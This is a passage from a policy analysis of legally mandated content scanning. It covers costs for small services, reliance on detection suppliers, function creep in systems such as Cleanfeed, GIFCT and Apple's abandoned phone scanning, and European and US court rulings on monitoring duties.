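The usual remedy is to exempt small services. In November 2023 Ofcom proposed exempting file-sharing services with 70,000 or fewer monthly British users from hash matching. It dropped the threshold a year later, partly because offenders could move to services just below it. Some smaller sites also held much more child sexual abuse material than the service on which Ofcom had based its model. Most of the providers that received removal notices from Project Arachnid, a Canadian programme that searches for such material, were file-sharing services, and some of those would have been exempt.

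Ofcom had also worried that the organisations that supply fingerprint databases could not cope with the extra demand, but responses to its consultation made it less concerned.

Ofcom's measure on intimate images has no blanket exemption for small and micro businesses either. DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* justifies this by the importance of addressing the harm, but acknowledges that robust quantitative evidence on the measure's effects is lacking. In November 2026 Ofcom widened the range of services that should match known CSAM, while, according to Martin, the more expensive duty to look for new images falls on large platforms. The 2025 proposals went further, covering high-risk file-storage services of any size, according to Open Rights Group's *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025).

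This division puts the cheaper duty on small services and the expensive one on companies that can afford it. It also gives offenders a reason to share new images on small services that look only for known ones. Those services may still help uncover new images, because people who store known images often store new ones too, and police may find these when a match leads them to someone's collection.

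Size thresholds cause less trouble when they decide who pays the regulator, because offenders gain nothing by moving to a service that is exempt from a fee. In *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, Kendall (2025), as technology secretary, accepted Ofcom's recommendation that only companies with at least £250 million in qualifying worldwide revenue should pay its online safety fees. A government could also use large platforms' fees to pay for small services' tools and legal advice, which would keep risky sites under the duty and lower its cost to them.

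### Free tools and shared databases

Defenders of detection duties reply that small services don't need to build anything. Charities provide some lists and tools cheaply or for free. ROOST, a non-profit launched in 2025 with backing from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, develops free open-source safety software. Ofcom also plans to offer small, high-risk services help with matching intimate images, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*.

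Free software does little for the smallest services and could save large ones a greater share of their costs. Ofcom assumes that the yearly cost of software, hardware and data rises in proportion to the number of users, from a minimum of £1,000 to £1 million for a service that reaches everyone in Britain. For the file-sharing service with 70,000 users, that is about £1,000 of at least £8,000 in running costs, and the rest pays for maintenance and staff. For the service with 7 million users, it is about £100,000, or roughly half of even the highest estimate of its running costs.

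Small services need labour more than software, so a shared team that reviewed matches and filed reports for many sites would help them more than another free tool. However, more outsiders would then see users' files.

Free tools also work better for known material than for new material. A small forum can use a list of fingerprints with little expertise, because somebody else has already judged each picture. With a free classifier, the forum must choose a threshold, test the results on its own users' posts and review the posts it flags. It can't easily run its own tests for CSAM, because possessing the test images would be a crime. Small providers already lag behind on detection, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*.

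### Dependence on a few suppliers

Shared tools lower costs by concentrating the work in a few organisations. Ofcom recommends that services use a database such as StopNCII, which it calls the market leader, and has since partnered with SWGfL, which runs StopNCII. With a single database, victims do not have to submit the same image repeatedly, but a wrong entry can remove a harmless image from every site that uses the database, and a technical failure can stop detection on all of them.

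Suppliers that advise governments on detection may gain customers when it is required. The IWF charges companies for membership, and according to its *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*, its evidence shaped the November 2026 rules that extended hash matching to more sites. Britain's safety-technology industry, which also includes age verification, has 145 firms and £704 million in annual revenue. Demand is rising as Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, according to MLex's *UK safety tech sector grows as Online Safety Act compliance boosts demand* (2026).

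FIPR (2026), a British think tank on internet policy, objects that the Act places "considerable power in the hands of technology providers" and does little to regulate the business models that cause much of the harm. On that view, a platform can buy a detection product instead of changing a profitable but dangerous service.

The sharpest dispute concerns Thorn, a non-profit that sells a detection product called Safer. Safer's price depends on factors such as the customer's industry, size and number of files checked. In September 2023 the news site Balkan Insight published an investigation into Thorn's lobbying for the European Commission's proposal to make detection compulsory. It reported that Thorn had close access to the Commission and had paid a lobbying firm more than €600,000 in 2022. Thorn was listed as a charity in the EU's lobbying register, although detection orders would have created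 demand for its software. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible, rejected the suggestion of improper influence. The EU's ombudsman later criticised how Europol had handled the move of one of its officials to Thorn.

Officials can come to rely on a seller's own account of its product, as the Commission did when it misread Thorn's precision figure. Compulsory independent testing, which Ofcom has advised against, would catch such mistakes. Thorn's interest in selling detection tools doesn't make its arguments wrong. It has no shareholders, and because it builds the tools, it knows more about them than most legislators do. Some opponents of scanning, such as the privacy-software company Mullvad, also have products to sell.

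## Whether scanning spreads to other purposes

Opponents of a detection duty also worry about function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. A system that looks for child abuse images could later look for pirated films or pictures of a protest.

Scanning can spread to other purposes in three ways. The people who run a database can add new kinds of content to it. A legislator, regulator or court can extend a duty to new harms. Or an agency can take data that companies collected to fight one crime and use them against another.

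Cost is one reason to expect scanning to spread to other purposes. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), a paper by 14 security researchers, argues that democracies restrain state intrusion partly by making searches expensive. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. Once a platform has a working scanner, searching for one more picture costs almost nothing. Courts and regulators weigh costs against benefits, so each new use is easier to justify once someone has paid for the scanner.

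### A child abuse filter and a piracy site

The best-documented case began in 2004, when British Telecom (BT) launched Cleanfeed to block web pages on the Internet Watch Foundation's list of child abuse material. Cleanfeed first checks whether a customer's request is going to a server that hosts anything on the list. If so, it blocks the page only if its exact address is listed.

According to TorrentFreak's *Hollywood Force ISP To Use Child Abuse Filter Against File-Sharing Site*, BT director Mike Galvin said in 2004 that the company would cancel Cleanfeed, its child abuse filter, if pressure to use it for other purposes became too great. The music industry had apparently already approached another provider about blocking piracy with a similar system.

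In March 2010 the High Court ruled that Newzbin, a site that helped paying users download films, infringed copyright. The site closed, and a copy called Newzbin2 soon opened outside the court's jurisdiction. The film studios then went to court for an order requiring BT to block Newzbin2 with the system it used to block child abuse pages. Their trade association said it had chosen BT because BT was the largest provider and "already has the technology in place".

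BT warned that a flood of similar requests would follow. According to *NewzBin2* (2011), a case note, Mr Justice Arnold thought this unlikely because such cases took so much effort and expense that studios would pursue only the worst sites. He ruled for the studios on 28 July 2011. One of his reasons, according to a digest of the judgment, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, was that BT had proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems and could not deny it in this case. The final order, in October, required BT to block the site and allowed it to use Cleanfeed, as Light Blue Touchpaper's *Will LBT be blocked?* explains.

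By October 2014 film studios, record companies and football's Premier League had obtained blocking orders against 41 sites, according to the list in the High Court's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014). In that case, about ten years after Cleanfeed was launched to block child abuse pages, Arnold extended blocking to six sites selling counterfeit luxury goods, although no statute specifically provided for blocking on trade-mark grounds. He noted that internet providers had already bought much of the technology to block child abuse pages or offer parental controls, so one more order cost them relatively little.

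However, the case is weaker evidence than it first appears. The law that let courts order copyright blocks dates from 2003, a year before Cleanfeed. Sky and TalkTalk used separate equipment for copyright orders, never their child abuse filters, so the studios could probably have won such orders without Cleanfeed. Cleanfeed also checks the addresses of web pages, not what people write to each other.

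Arnold had not seen a flood of cases by 2014 either. Blocking spread slowly while the rightsholders who wanted it had to pay around £14,000 per site for each copyright application, plus about £3,600 a year for monitoring.

### A terrorism database with widening criteria

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a database through which companies share hashes of terrorist material. At first it accepted only images and videos from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, according to GIFCT. In 2019 it added footage that attackers themselves record or live-stream.

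Two years later GIFCT (2021) called its lack of a framework for extremists across the ideological spectrum a "critical gap". It then extended its coverage to attackers' manifestos, extremist groups' branded publications and links to terrorist content. For producers outside the UN list, GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) requires that the producer not be a government body, that the content carry a recognisable sign of a violent group or ideology, that the ideology have hatred of a protected group at its core, and that the content call for violence.

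Anyone could check whether a name was on the UN list, while the newer tests require judgement. The database has also grown, from 320,000 hashes in 2021 (ASIS, *Tech Counterterrorism Organization Expands Focus to Include Ethnonationalists, Domestic Extremists*) to about 2.4 million in 2025 (GIFCT, 2026), though the two figures may not be comparable because the earlier one counted only visually distinct items. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that seven companies joined in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic. A wrong entry can therefore affect more services than before.

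It is debatable whether this is function creep, because the purpose is still to counter terrorism. GIFCT says that widening the criteria helps to correct a bias towards Islamist extremism. That aim is reasonable, since the EU rights agency found that moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims. But an industry body made the change, and no legislature voted on it. Civil-society organisations had already objected to the database's increasing use and scope, and to a persistent lack of transparency, in a letter published by CDT (2020), an American digital-rights group.

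A voluntary database can also influence legislation. According to Just Security, the European Commission's proposed law on terrorist content called on platforms to expand their use of tools like GIFCT's.

### Europol's request for scanning data

In July 2022, weeks after the Commission proposed compulsory scanning for child abuse, senior officials from the Commission and the EU police agency Europol met to discuss the proposal. Fotiadis, Stavinoha and Zandonini (2023) obtained the minutes through a freedom-of-information request and reported on them in *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation*. Europol asked for unfiltered access to the data that scanning would produce, and wanted the AI technology applied to other crimes. According to Techzine's *Europol sought unlimited access to data from chat services*, Europol also wanted to use the data without limits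 and train its own AI models on it.

About half of the reports that reach German police do not concern a crime under German law, so an agency that took every report unfiltered would also collect innocent people's pictures and conversations. EDRi warned in 2022 that the proposed law could lead authorities to keep data about people even after confirming their innocence.

Searching for other crimes could produce even more false alarms. Abelson and colleagues report that Europol has already searched text for about 5,000 words in several languages, including slang for drugs and guns. They argue that scanning everyone's phone for such a list would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists.

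Europol's request shows that a police agency wanted to extend scanning, but it does not show that anyone agreed. The EU still does not require scanning, and under the proposal the EU Centre would have filtered reports before the police saw them.

The public learned of the request only because journalists asked for the minutes. Another person who asked for Europol's exchanges with the Commission about the proposal had to complain to the EU's ombudsman. The ombudsman's inquiry took 16 months and ended in November 2025 with a solution "partly achieved", according to the European Ombudsman's *The refusal by the European Union Agency for Law Enforcement Cooperation (Europol)* (2025).

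### Scanning on the phone

Client-side scanning gets around end-to-end encryption because the user's phone checks a message before encrypting it:

1. An organisation such as the Internet Watch Foundation supplies a list of hashes.
2. The company sends the list to every phone in a software update.
3. The phone compares the user's files with the list.
4. If it finds a match, the company's servers may check the file again, and an employee may look at it.
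5. The company reports confirmed matches to the authorities where the law requires it.

EU negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content from their law, but scanning on the phone itself matters to the debate about function creep. A phone holds far more than its owner sends, and Abelson and colleagues point out that a small change to the software could extend the search to files the owner never meant to share.

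Apple published the first concrete design in August 2021. It planned to check photographs only if the owner used iCloud Photos, its online storage service. An image would go on the list only if child-safety organisations in two different countries had supplied it. Apple would learn nothing about a user's matches until there were at least 30. It would then receive low-resolution copies of the matching images, run a second, secret hash function on them and have an employee review them before reporting anyone.

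The threshold of 30 is a strong protection against accidents. Suppose the software wrongly matches one photograph in a million, and a user has 20,000 photographs. The expected number of false matches, *λ*, is 0.02. About 2% of such users would have at least one false match, which is 20 million people out of a billion. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one collection is roughly

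$$P(\text{30 or more}) \approx \frac{\lambda^{30}}{30!}\,e^{-\lambda} \approx 4 \times 10^{-84}$$

In practice, that would never happen. But errors are not fully independent, so a person who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of one scene could get 40 false matches. The threshold also means someone with 29 known abuse images would go unnoticed.

Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem. Within 48 hours after code for Apple's hash function was published, anonymous users had made harmless-looking images that matched a chosen target, and they released a toolkit for making more. Apple's second hash function and human review might have caught these images, but an attacker could still have flooded the reviewers.

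Abelson and colleagues credit Apple with a serious engineering effort, but they object that the main limits on its scanning system were company policies. Apple could lower the threshold or drop the two-country rule if a government pressured it. It had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and in 2021 it removed a Russian opposition voting app from its store. Friendly governments, such as those of Russia and Belarus, could also get around the two-country rule by submitting the same list.

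Apple delayed the launch after researchers published the attacks, and in December 2022 it abandoned the plan. Its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, explained why in a 2023 letter to Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign group. He wrote that scanning would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Apple markets its phones on privacy, so it had a commercial reason to say this. But critics had made the same argument against Apple's own system, which was the most careful then available.

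Apple uses software that warns children about nude pictures on their phones. ECLAG cites it, along with WhatsApp's checks for malicious links, as proof that scanning can work alongside encryption. Abelson and colleagues reply that antivirus software protects the phone's owner, while the scanning they oppose can report the owner to someone else. Software that only warns its user also carries less risk of function creep, because it is of little use to a government that wants to find dissidents.

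### Why a secret list can't be checked

Organisations have good reason to keep hash lists of abuse images secret, because offenders with a list could test which of their pictures would be detected. Some hashes also reveal part of the original image. A researcher showed that a PhotoDNA hash can be turned back into a 26-by-26-pixel thumbnail, sometimes clear enough to identify a person.

A user who wants to know what the scanning software looks for sees only strings of digits. An auditor might prove that every phone has the same list of strings and that two organisations supplied each entry. But without the pictures, which are illegal to possess, neither the auditor nor the user can tell whether an entry represents an abuse image or a photograph of a protest.

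Even an honest organisation that checks every picture can be deceived. Someone could alter a real abuse image until its hash matched that of a famous photograph of the Tiananmen protests, then submit it. The staff would see an abuse image and add its hash to the list. Every phone holding the protest photograph would then report a match.

If a picture of a protest were flagged, a human reviewer would notice and discard it. To misuse such a system, a government would also have to control or remove the reviewers. Reviewers' decisions partly check the list used for matching, because unusual entries would lead to an unusual number of rejections. Google's reviewers rejected very few matches in 2023 and 2024, so their decisions give no sign that the list was full of political pictures. This check depends on Google reporting honestly and on reviewers being free to object.

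China's Green Dam software shows what can happen without such checks. From 2009 the government required it on every new computer sold in the country and presented it as a pornography filter. It also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Researchers who examined the software could recognise those phrases as political, which they could not have done from a list of hashes.

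### Whether extension is a democratic choice

Supporters of a duty can reply that an elected parliament makes a democratic choice when it openly decides to cover another harm. Someone who wants platforms to find intimate images shared without consent will see that extension as progress. This reply is good where legislators make the decision, but in the cases above others often made it.

| System | First purpose | Later purpose | Who decided |
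|---|---|---|---|
| BT's Cleanfeed | Child abuse pages | Film piracy | A court, under an earlier law |
| GIFCT's database | Material from groups on the UN list | Attackers' footage, manifestos and other extremist material | An industry body, after consulting experts |
| Britain's codes | Known child abuse images | Intimate images and terrorist content | Ofcom, subject to Parliament's objection |
| EU scanning data | Child abuse | Other crimes | Nobody yet; Europol asked |

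Britain comes closest to the democratic ideal because Ofcom consulted the public and published its reasons, whereas Europol made its request in a closed meeting. Abelson and colleagues also mention the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the US government based on its interpretation of the Patriot Act. Legislators had passed that law openly, but the public could not tell from its wording alone how the government would use it.

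ECLAG says detection tools serve only to find child abuse, and that repurposing them would be "extremely difficult and costly". It compares them to a metal detector, which finds only metal. The comparison fails for hash matching, which detects whatever is on the list. ECLAG itself names Facebook's PDQ and TMK among the tools for finding abuse images, and GIFCT says its terrorism database supports both.

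ECLAG's claim is more convincing for classifiers, because a company has to collect examples and retrain a classifier before it can recognise a new kind of content. But general-purpose AI models are weakening that obstacle. A company can sometimes change what a model such as GPT-5.1 looks for just by rewriting its instructions, though the model may make many mistakes.

ECLAG also points out that companies have scanned for over a decade, which is some evidence that scanning does not spread to other purposes. Abelson and colleagues warn that governments might secretly add political images to abuse databases, but they give no example of this happening. Still, secret lists would make such abuse hard to discover, and most of the record comes from voluntary scanning. A company that scans by choice can stop if a government asks for too much, as BT threatened to do in 2004, but a company legally required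 to scan would not have that option.

### Which safeguards have held

Audits of shared databases have been late and mostly internal. GIFCT first sampled and reviewed its own hashes in 2022, five years after the database began (GIFCT, 2022). An outside research consortium later recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT planned to carry them out during 2025 (GIFCT, *Hash-Sharing Database Review*). Reviews like these can find entries that break the criteria, but they don't stop GIFCT from widening the criteria.

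The consultancy BSR assessed Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share warning signs of child exploitation. It recommended exploring outside audits and access for researchers, but warned that publishing more about the programme might lead governments to coerce companies into sharing users' information.

Purpose limits have held better where they applied to a separate list. In 2014, ten years after Cleanfeed's launch, the Internet Watch Foundation's list still covered only child abuse, even though courts had ordered providers to block many other sites. BT had said it intended to cancel Cleanfeed if its scope grew, but the scope grew anyway. A law that names the permitted content and gives the list to a body with no interest in other crimes should protect users better than a company's promise. The planned EU Centre could be such a body, but the law would also have to stop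 the police from reusing the resulting reports.

Expiry dates have made politicians decide again whether to allow scanning, but they haven't always stopped it. Four of the largest companies kept scanning after the EU's permission lapsed in April 2026.

An expiry date should work better on an order than on a permission. In the counterfeit-goods case, Arnold decided that the blocking orders would lapse, provisionally after two years, unless the internet providers agreed to continue or the court renewed them. To keep an unwilling provider blocking, the brand owners would have to make their case again. A detection duty with the same rule would leave the scanner in place but require the government to justify its continued use.

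## What courts have allowed

Laws requiring platforms to detect harmful content must stay within limits that courts enforce. In Europe, these are a ban on general monitoring and the rights to privacy and free expression. In the United States, they are the First Amendment, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, and the Fourth Amendment. European judges have mostly considered what the software must find and whether it can recognise that material, while American judges have focused more on who decided to search for or delete content.

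### The European ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*, forbids any general obligation on platforms to monitor what users store or send, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The Act's preamble, in Hannes Snellman's *Recitals DSA 30*, extends the ban to duties that are general in practice even if not in wording, but permits monitoring "in a specific case". The rule dates from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has spent years deciding what counts as specific.

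In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the CJEU rejected a request by a Belgian society that collects musicians' royalties to make the social network Netlog filter all uploads for works in the society's catalogue. The filter would have covered every user, indefinitely and at Netlog's expense. It would also have processed users' personal data and might have blocked lawful uses of music. The proposed filter compared uploads with a list of known works, much as hash matching does, so relying on a list doesn't by itself make a filtering duty lawful.

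An Austrian court found that a Facebook post insulting the politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek was unlawful. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a court may order a platform to remove identical copies of an unlawful post, whoever posts them, and "equivalent" posts that convey essentially the same message. The order must specify what to look for, so that automated tools can find it and the platform doesn't have to judge for itself whether a variation is unlawful.

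The CJEU treats the duty to find one insult as specific because the target is specific, even though the platform has to check every post to find it. This does little to address the objection to any search of innocent users.

In *Poland v Parliament* (2022), the CJEU upheld a copyright directive that makes video-sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to block works that rightsholders have identified. The judges accepted that large platforms can't do this without automated filters, and that filters restrict free expression. They found the restriction justified because the directive protects lawful uploads such as parody, gives users a quick way to complain, and does not require platforms to block content if they would have to assess its legality independently. Under the ruling, a filter that can't adequately tell lawful from unlawful content violates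 freedom of expression. The court set no maximum error rate, so legislators still don't know how accurate a filter must be.

### Adverts that a marketplace must check first

In December 2025 the CJEU used data-protection law to impose a duty to check content before publication. An advert on Publi24, a Romanian classifieds site run by Russmedia, had falsely offered a woman's sexual services and shown her photographs and phone number. The company removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

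According to the CJEU's *Data protection* (2025), a marketplace must identify adverts containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, before it publishes them, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advert unless that person has explicitly consented or another exemption applies. It must also take measures to prevent such adverts from being copied. Platforms are normally not liable for users' illegal content until they know about it, but this "hosting exemption" does not excuse them from data-protection duties.

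The CJEU said that these duties are not general monitoring. Keller (2026) argues in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* that this is hard to accept, because the site probably has to review every advert and certainly has to assess legality itself, which the Glawischnig-Piesczek ruling was meant to prevent. Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, adds that the judgment mentions none of the safeguards that saved the copyright rules, and that Russmedia did not file a brief at the CJEU.

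The result is less surprising given that the e-Commerce Directive already excluded data protection from its scope, as EU Law Analysis (2025) points out. The duty is also easier to perform than detecting fraud. Software only has to pick out adverts that mention sensitive matters, and much of the remaining work is an identity check, so a false positive delays an honest advertiser's advert rather than blocking it. But Keller warns that the identity check could turn classifieds sites into registries of sex workers and drive some sex workers off the internet, where they would be in more danger.

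Nobody yet knows how far the ruling extends beyond classified adverts. Ordinary posts often contain sensitive facts about other people, so claimants will try to use the ruling against social networks. Keller expects the largest platforms to adapt the scanners they already have and smaller rivals to struggle.

### Platforms whose algorithms choose what people see

In June 2026 the CJEU made it less clear which platforms the ban on general monitoring protects. The case involved Coyote System, whose driving app relays users' warnings about police checks. French law lets the authorities temporarily prohibit such apps from relaying warnings about certain checks in a limited area, and Coyote argued that complying would force it to monitor its users.

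According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), the court held that a company controls users' information if its algorithm determines under what conditions, how and in what order that information appears. Merely categorising and indexing information is not control. A company with control isn't a neutral host, even if no employee has seen the information, so it can't rely on the hosting exemption or the ban on general monitoring.

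Nearly all large social networks rank posts by algorithm, so a broad reading of the judgment would remove the ban's protection from the companies that most proposals for a detection duty target. The law firm D Young & Co reads the judgment as letting EU countries require such platforms to monitor actively. Linklaters, in *The end of the hosting defence as we know it*, expects the hosting exemption to be "largely nugatory" for many modern platforms. FitzGerald (2026) writes in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* that the judgment, taken at face value, eviscerates the exemption.

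Other lawyers read the ruling more narrowly. De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* stresses that the algorithm must determine distribution in the company's own interest, and that the court left French judges to decide whether Coyote's does. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* notes that the court did not overturn an earlier decision that YouTube could recommend videos to suit users' preferences and remain a neutral host. The narrow reading fits the DSA better, since the Act regulates recommendation systems on services it classes as hosts. But a feed designed to maximise a company's advertising revenue could fail even the narrow test.

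A month later the same court ruled on a €750,000 fine that Italy's communications regulator had imposed on Google over YouTube videos promoting gambling. Google had reviewed the main theme and the most viewed or newest videos of the creator's channel before agreeing to share advertising revenue with the creator. According to the CJEU's *Multimedia platforms* (2026), such a review gives a platform knowledge of the channel's essential content, so the platform can't claim the exemption for it.

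A company could conclude from the gambling case that it is safer not to look for illegal content. The DSA tries to prevent this by letting platforms search voluntarily without losing their liability exemption for that reason alone, but Keller points out that they can still lose it because of what they find. In *When Hosting Becomes Doing*, Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026) see an inherent tension between the neutrality that the exemption requires and the duties that the DSA places on the largest platforms.

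Even if a platform lost the protection of Article 8, a court could still rule against a law requiring it to use an inaccurate filter. The Netlog and Poland judgments also relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects users whether or not a platform counts as neutral.

EU countries also can't impose general duties of this kind on online services based elsewhere in the EU. Sousa (2026) explains in *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability* that they have to address individual companies and, except in urgent cases, must first notify the European Commission and ask the company's home country to act. Many of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so a French or German detection law would not automatically bind them.

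### Private and encrypted messages

Private messages have stronger protection than public posts. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, including Britain, ruled on this in *Podchasov v Russia* (2024). Russia's security service had ordered the messaging app Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it could not do so without weakening encryption for everyone. The court found that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages would in effect make providers weaken encryption for all users, and that it was disproportionate and violated the right to private life.

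The case did not directly test a detection duty, because Russian law also made providers store everybody's messages and gave the security service access without adequate safeguards. The judges did not rule on scanning on a user's phone either. A government could argue that such scanning leaves the encryption intact. Opponents would answer that it defeats the purpose of encryption, since someone other than the recipient may learn what the message contains.

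The human rights court allows some searches of people who are not suspects. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that intelligence agencies may intercept communications in bulk if an independent body authorises and supervises them, although it found Britain's safeguards inadequate. The CJEU set a stricter condition in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), allowing automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only while a country faces a serious threat to national security. Those data show who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they wrote. A permanent duty to scan the messages themselves for ordinary crimes would be hard to defend under that ruling, and the Council's lawyers reached a similar conclusion about the EU's proposed child sexual abuse regulation.

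### Which tools a European law could require

The European cases suggest that a detection duty is most likely to survive if it meets four conditions:

- A law, a court or another public body defines the target so precisely that the platform doesn't have to decide what is illegal.
- The software can recognise the target without blocking much lawful content, and users can quickly have mistakes reversed.
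- The cost and duration are proportionate for the service concerned.
- The duty leaves encryption alone and does not search the private messages of people whom nobody suspects.

Hash matching for known CSAM in public posts can meet all four. Experts have already judged the image, and its legality seldom depends on who uploads it. Reviewers confirmed about 99% of the matches that Google reported to the EU.

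Journalists may lawfully publish terrorist videos, so a law requiring platforms to detect these videos would also need exceptions and people to apply them. The same is true of copyright filters, which helps explain why the CJEU rejected one in the Netlog case but accepted one ten years later, when the legislation protected lawful uses.

A duty to run a fraud classifier on ordinary posts would probably fail the first condition. No authority would have identified the posts, so the platform would have to work out whether an investment exists. The court has said platforms can't be required to make that kind of independent assessment. A law could more safely require licence checks on financial advertisers, as the EU's planned payment rules do, or make platforms block copies of adverts that a regulator has found fraudulent. After *Coyote*, a platform that uses an algorithm to decide who sees which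 advert might not count as a neutral host. The ban on general monitoring would then not protect it, though the Charter's accuracy requirement still would.

Incitement classifiers are the hardest to defend. Even a search of tweets for explicit calls to kill returned mostly false positives, and a law that made platforms block posts based on such results would conflict with the accuracy requirement in the Poland case. The objection would be weaker if the classifier only decided which posts human reviewers read first, because it would block nothing by itself, but the reviewers would still be making legal judgements for the platform. An order to remove copies of a post that a court has already ruled to be incitement would closely follow the Glawischnig-Piesczek judgment.

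Governments have more freedom to make publishers liable for content after it is published. In *Delfi v Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights let Estonia hold a news site liable for clearly unlawful hateful comments that it failed to remove promptly, even though nobody complained until weeks later. The following year, the court ruled against Hungary for holding websites liable for comments that were merely offensive. *Delfi* concerned a commercial publisher that invited comments on its own articles, and the judges said the ruling did not cover social media, so it gives only limited support for making platforms liable.

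Software that looks for new CSAM falls between these examples. No one has judged the images in advance, but they are often visibly illegal. Britain is no longer bound by the EU's ban on general monitoring, but Ofcom's November measure on new images must still comply with the European Convention on Human Rights.

### American protection for platforms' choices

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate posts. The industry association NetChoice argued that the laws violated the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles, and that a state can't override those choices just to achieve a balance of opinion it prefers. The Court left open whether a feed that responds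 only to users' behaviour has the same protection.

A detection duty makes platforms remove posts rather than keep them, but it still overrides their choices about what to publish. A state can argue that nobody has a constitutional right to publish CSAM or fraud, but this argument fails if the duty also leads platforms to delete lawful posts. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them, because sellers would then stock only what they had inspected. A platform that had to pay for every illegal post it missed would likewise have a reason to remove lawful ones.

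Another reason incitement is a poor target for an American mandate is that *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) lets a state punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Much of what European countries prosecute as hate speech is lawful in the United States, so the same classifier would flag more protected speech there.

States have some recent rulings in their favour. Under *Moody*, anyone who wants a court to strike down a whole law on free-speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that NetChoice had not met this burden in its challenge to a state law on the design of online services for children, and it narrowed the order blocking the law, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta*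 (2026). The Supreme Court also let Texas require pornographic sites to verify visitors' ages in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but an age check does not require a site to judge what people post.

Regulating results instead of tools may not avoid the legal problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. American states may therefore be unable to copy some of the reporting duties that the EU's Digital Services Act relies on.

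### Section 230 and California's deepfake law

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It overrides conflicting state laws but does not protect platforms from federal criminal law. It mainly limits the states, since Congress can make exceptions or impose duties of its own, as it did with the Take It Down Act.

California's AB 2655 shows how Section 230 affects a detection duty. During set periods around an election, the 2024 law required large platforms to use state-of-the-art techniques to identify and remove deceptive AI-made or altered election content that users had reported. They also had to label some other deceptive content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, challenged the law, as did the satirical site The Babylon Bee, X and the video platform Rumble.

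Judge John Mendez ruled in August 2025 that AB 2655 violated Section 230, so he did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. He barred the state from enforcing a companion law, AB 2839, which restricted the election deepfakes themselves, and wrote that California "cannot preemptively sterilize political content", according to The Washington Times (2025).

The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025. It filed its opening brief in January 2026 and the challengers answered in March, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* from HLLI, the legal group that represents Kohls. X argues that the law forces platforms "to adopt a government-imposed system for regulating certain political content", as quoted in MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Kohls and others argue that it also discriminates against political speech.

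California has argued that these deepfakes are lies that cause "specific tangible harms" and that the First Amendment does not protect them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. That argument may help against the free-speech claim but does little against Section 230, which shields platforms even when the user's post is unlawful.

States might do better by regulating what a platform itself does. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue over a dangerous challenge that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The judges reasoned from *Moody* that if a feed is the platform's own expression, Section 230 doesn't protect it, because that law covers only other people's content. The next year another appeals court rejected a similar argument in a case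 against Meta. If the TikTok ruling prevails, American platforms, like European ones after *Coyote*, could have weaker immunity the more they shape what users see, though they would still have the First Amendment as a defense.

### Why compelled scanning could cost prosecutors their evidence

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and courts usually exclude evidence that the police obtain through one. The amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches for its own reasons. If Google chooses to scan its users' files and reports a match, the police have received the result of a private search. They may look at what Google's staff looked at, but generally need a warrant to search further.

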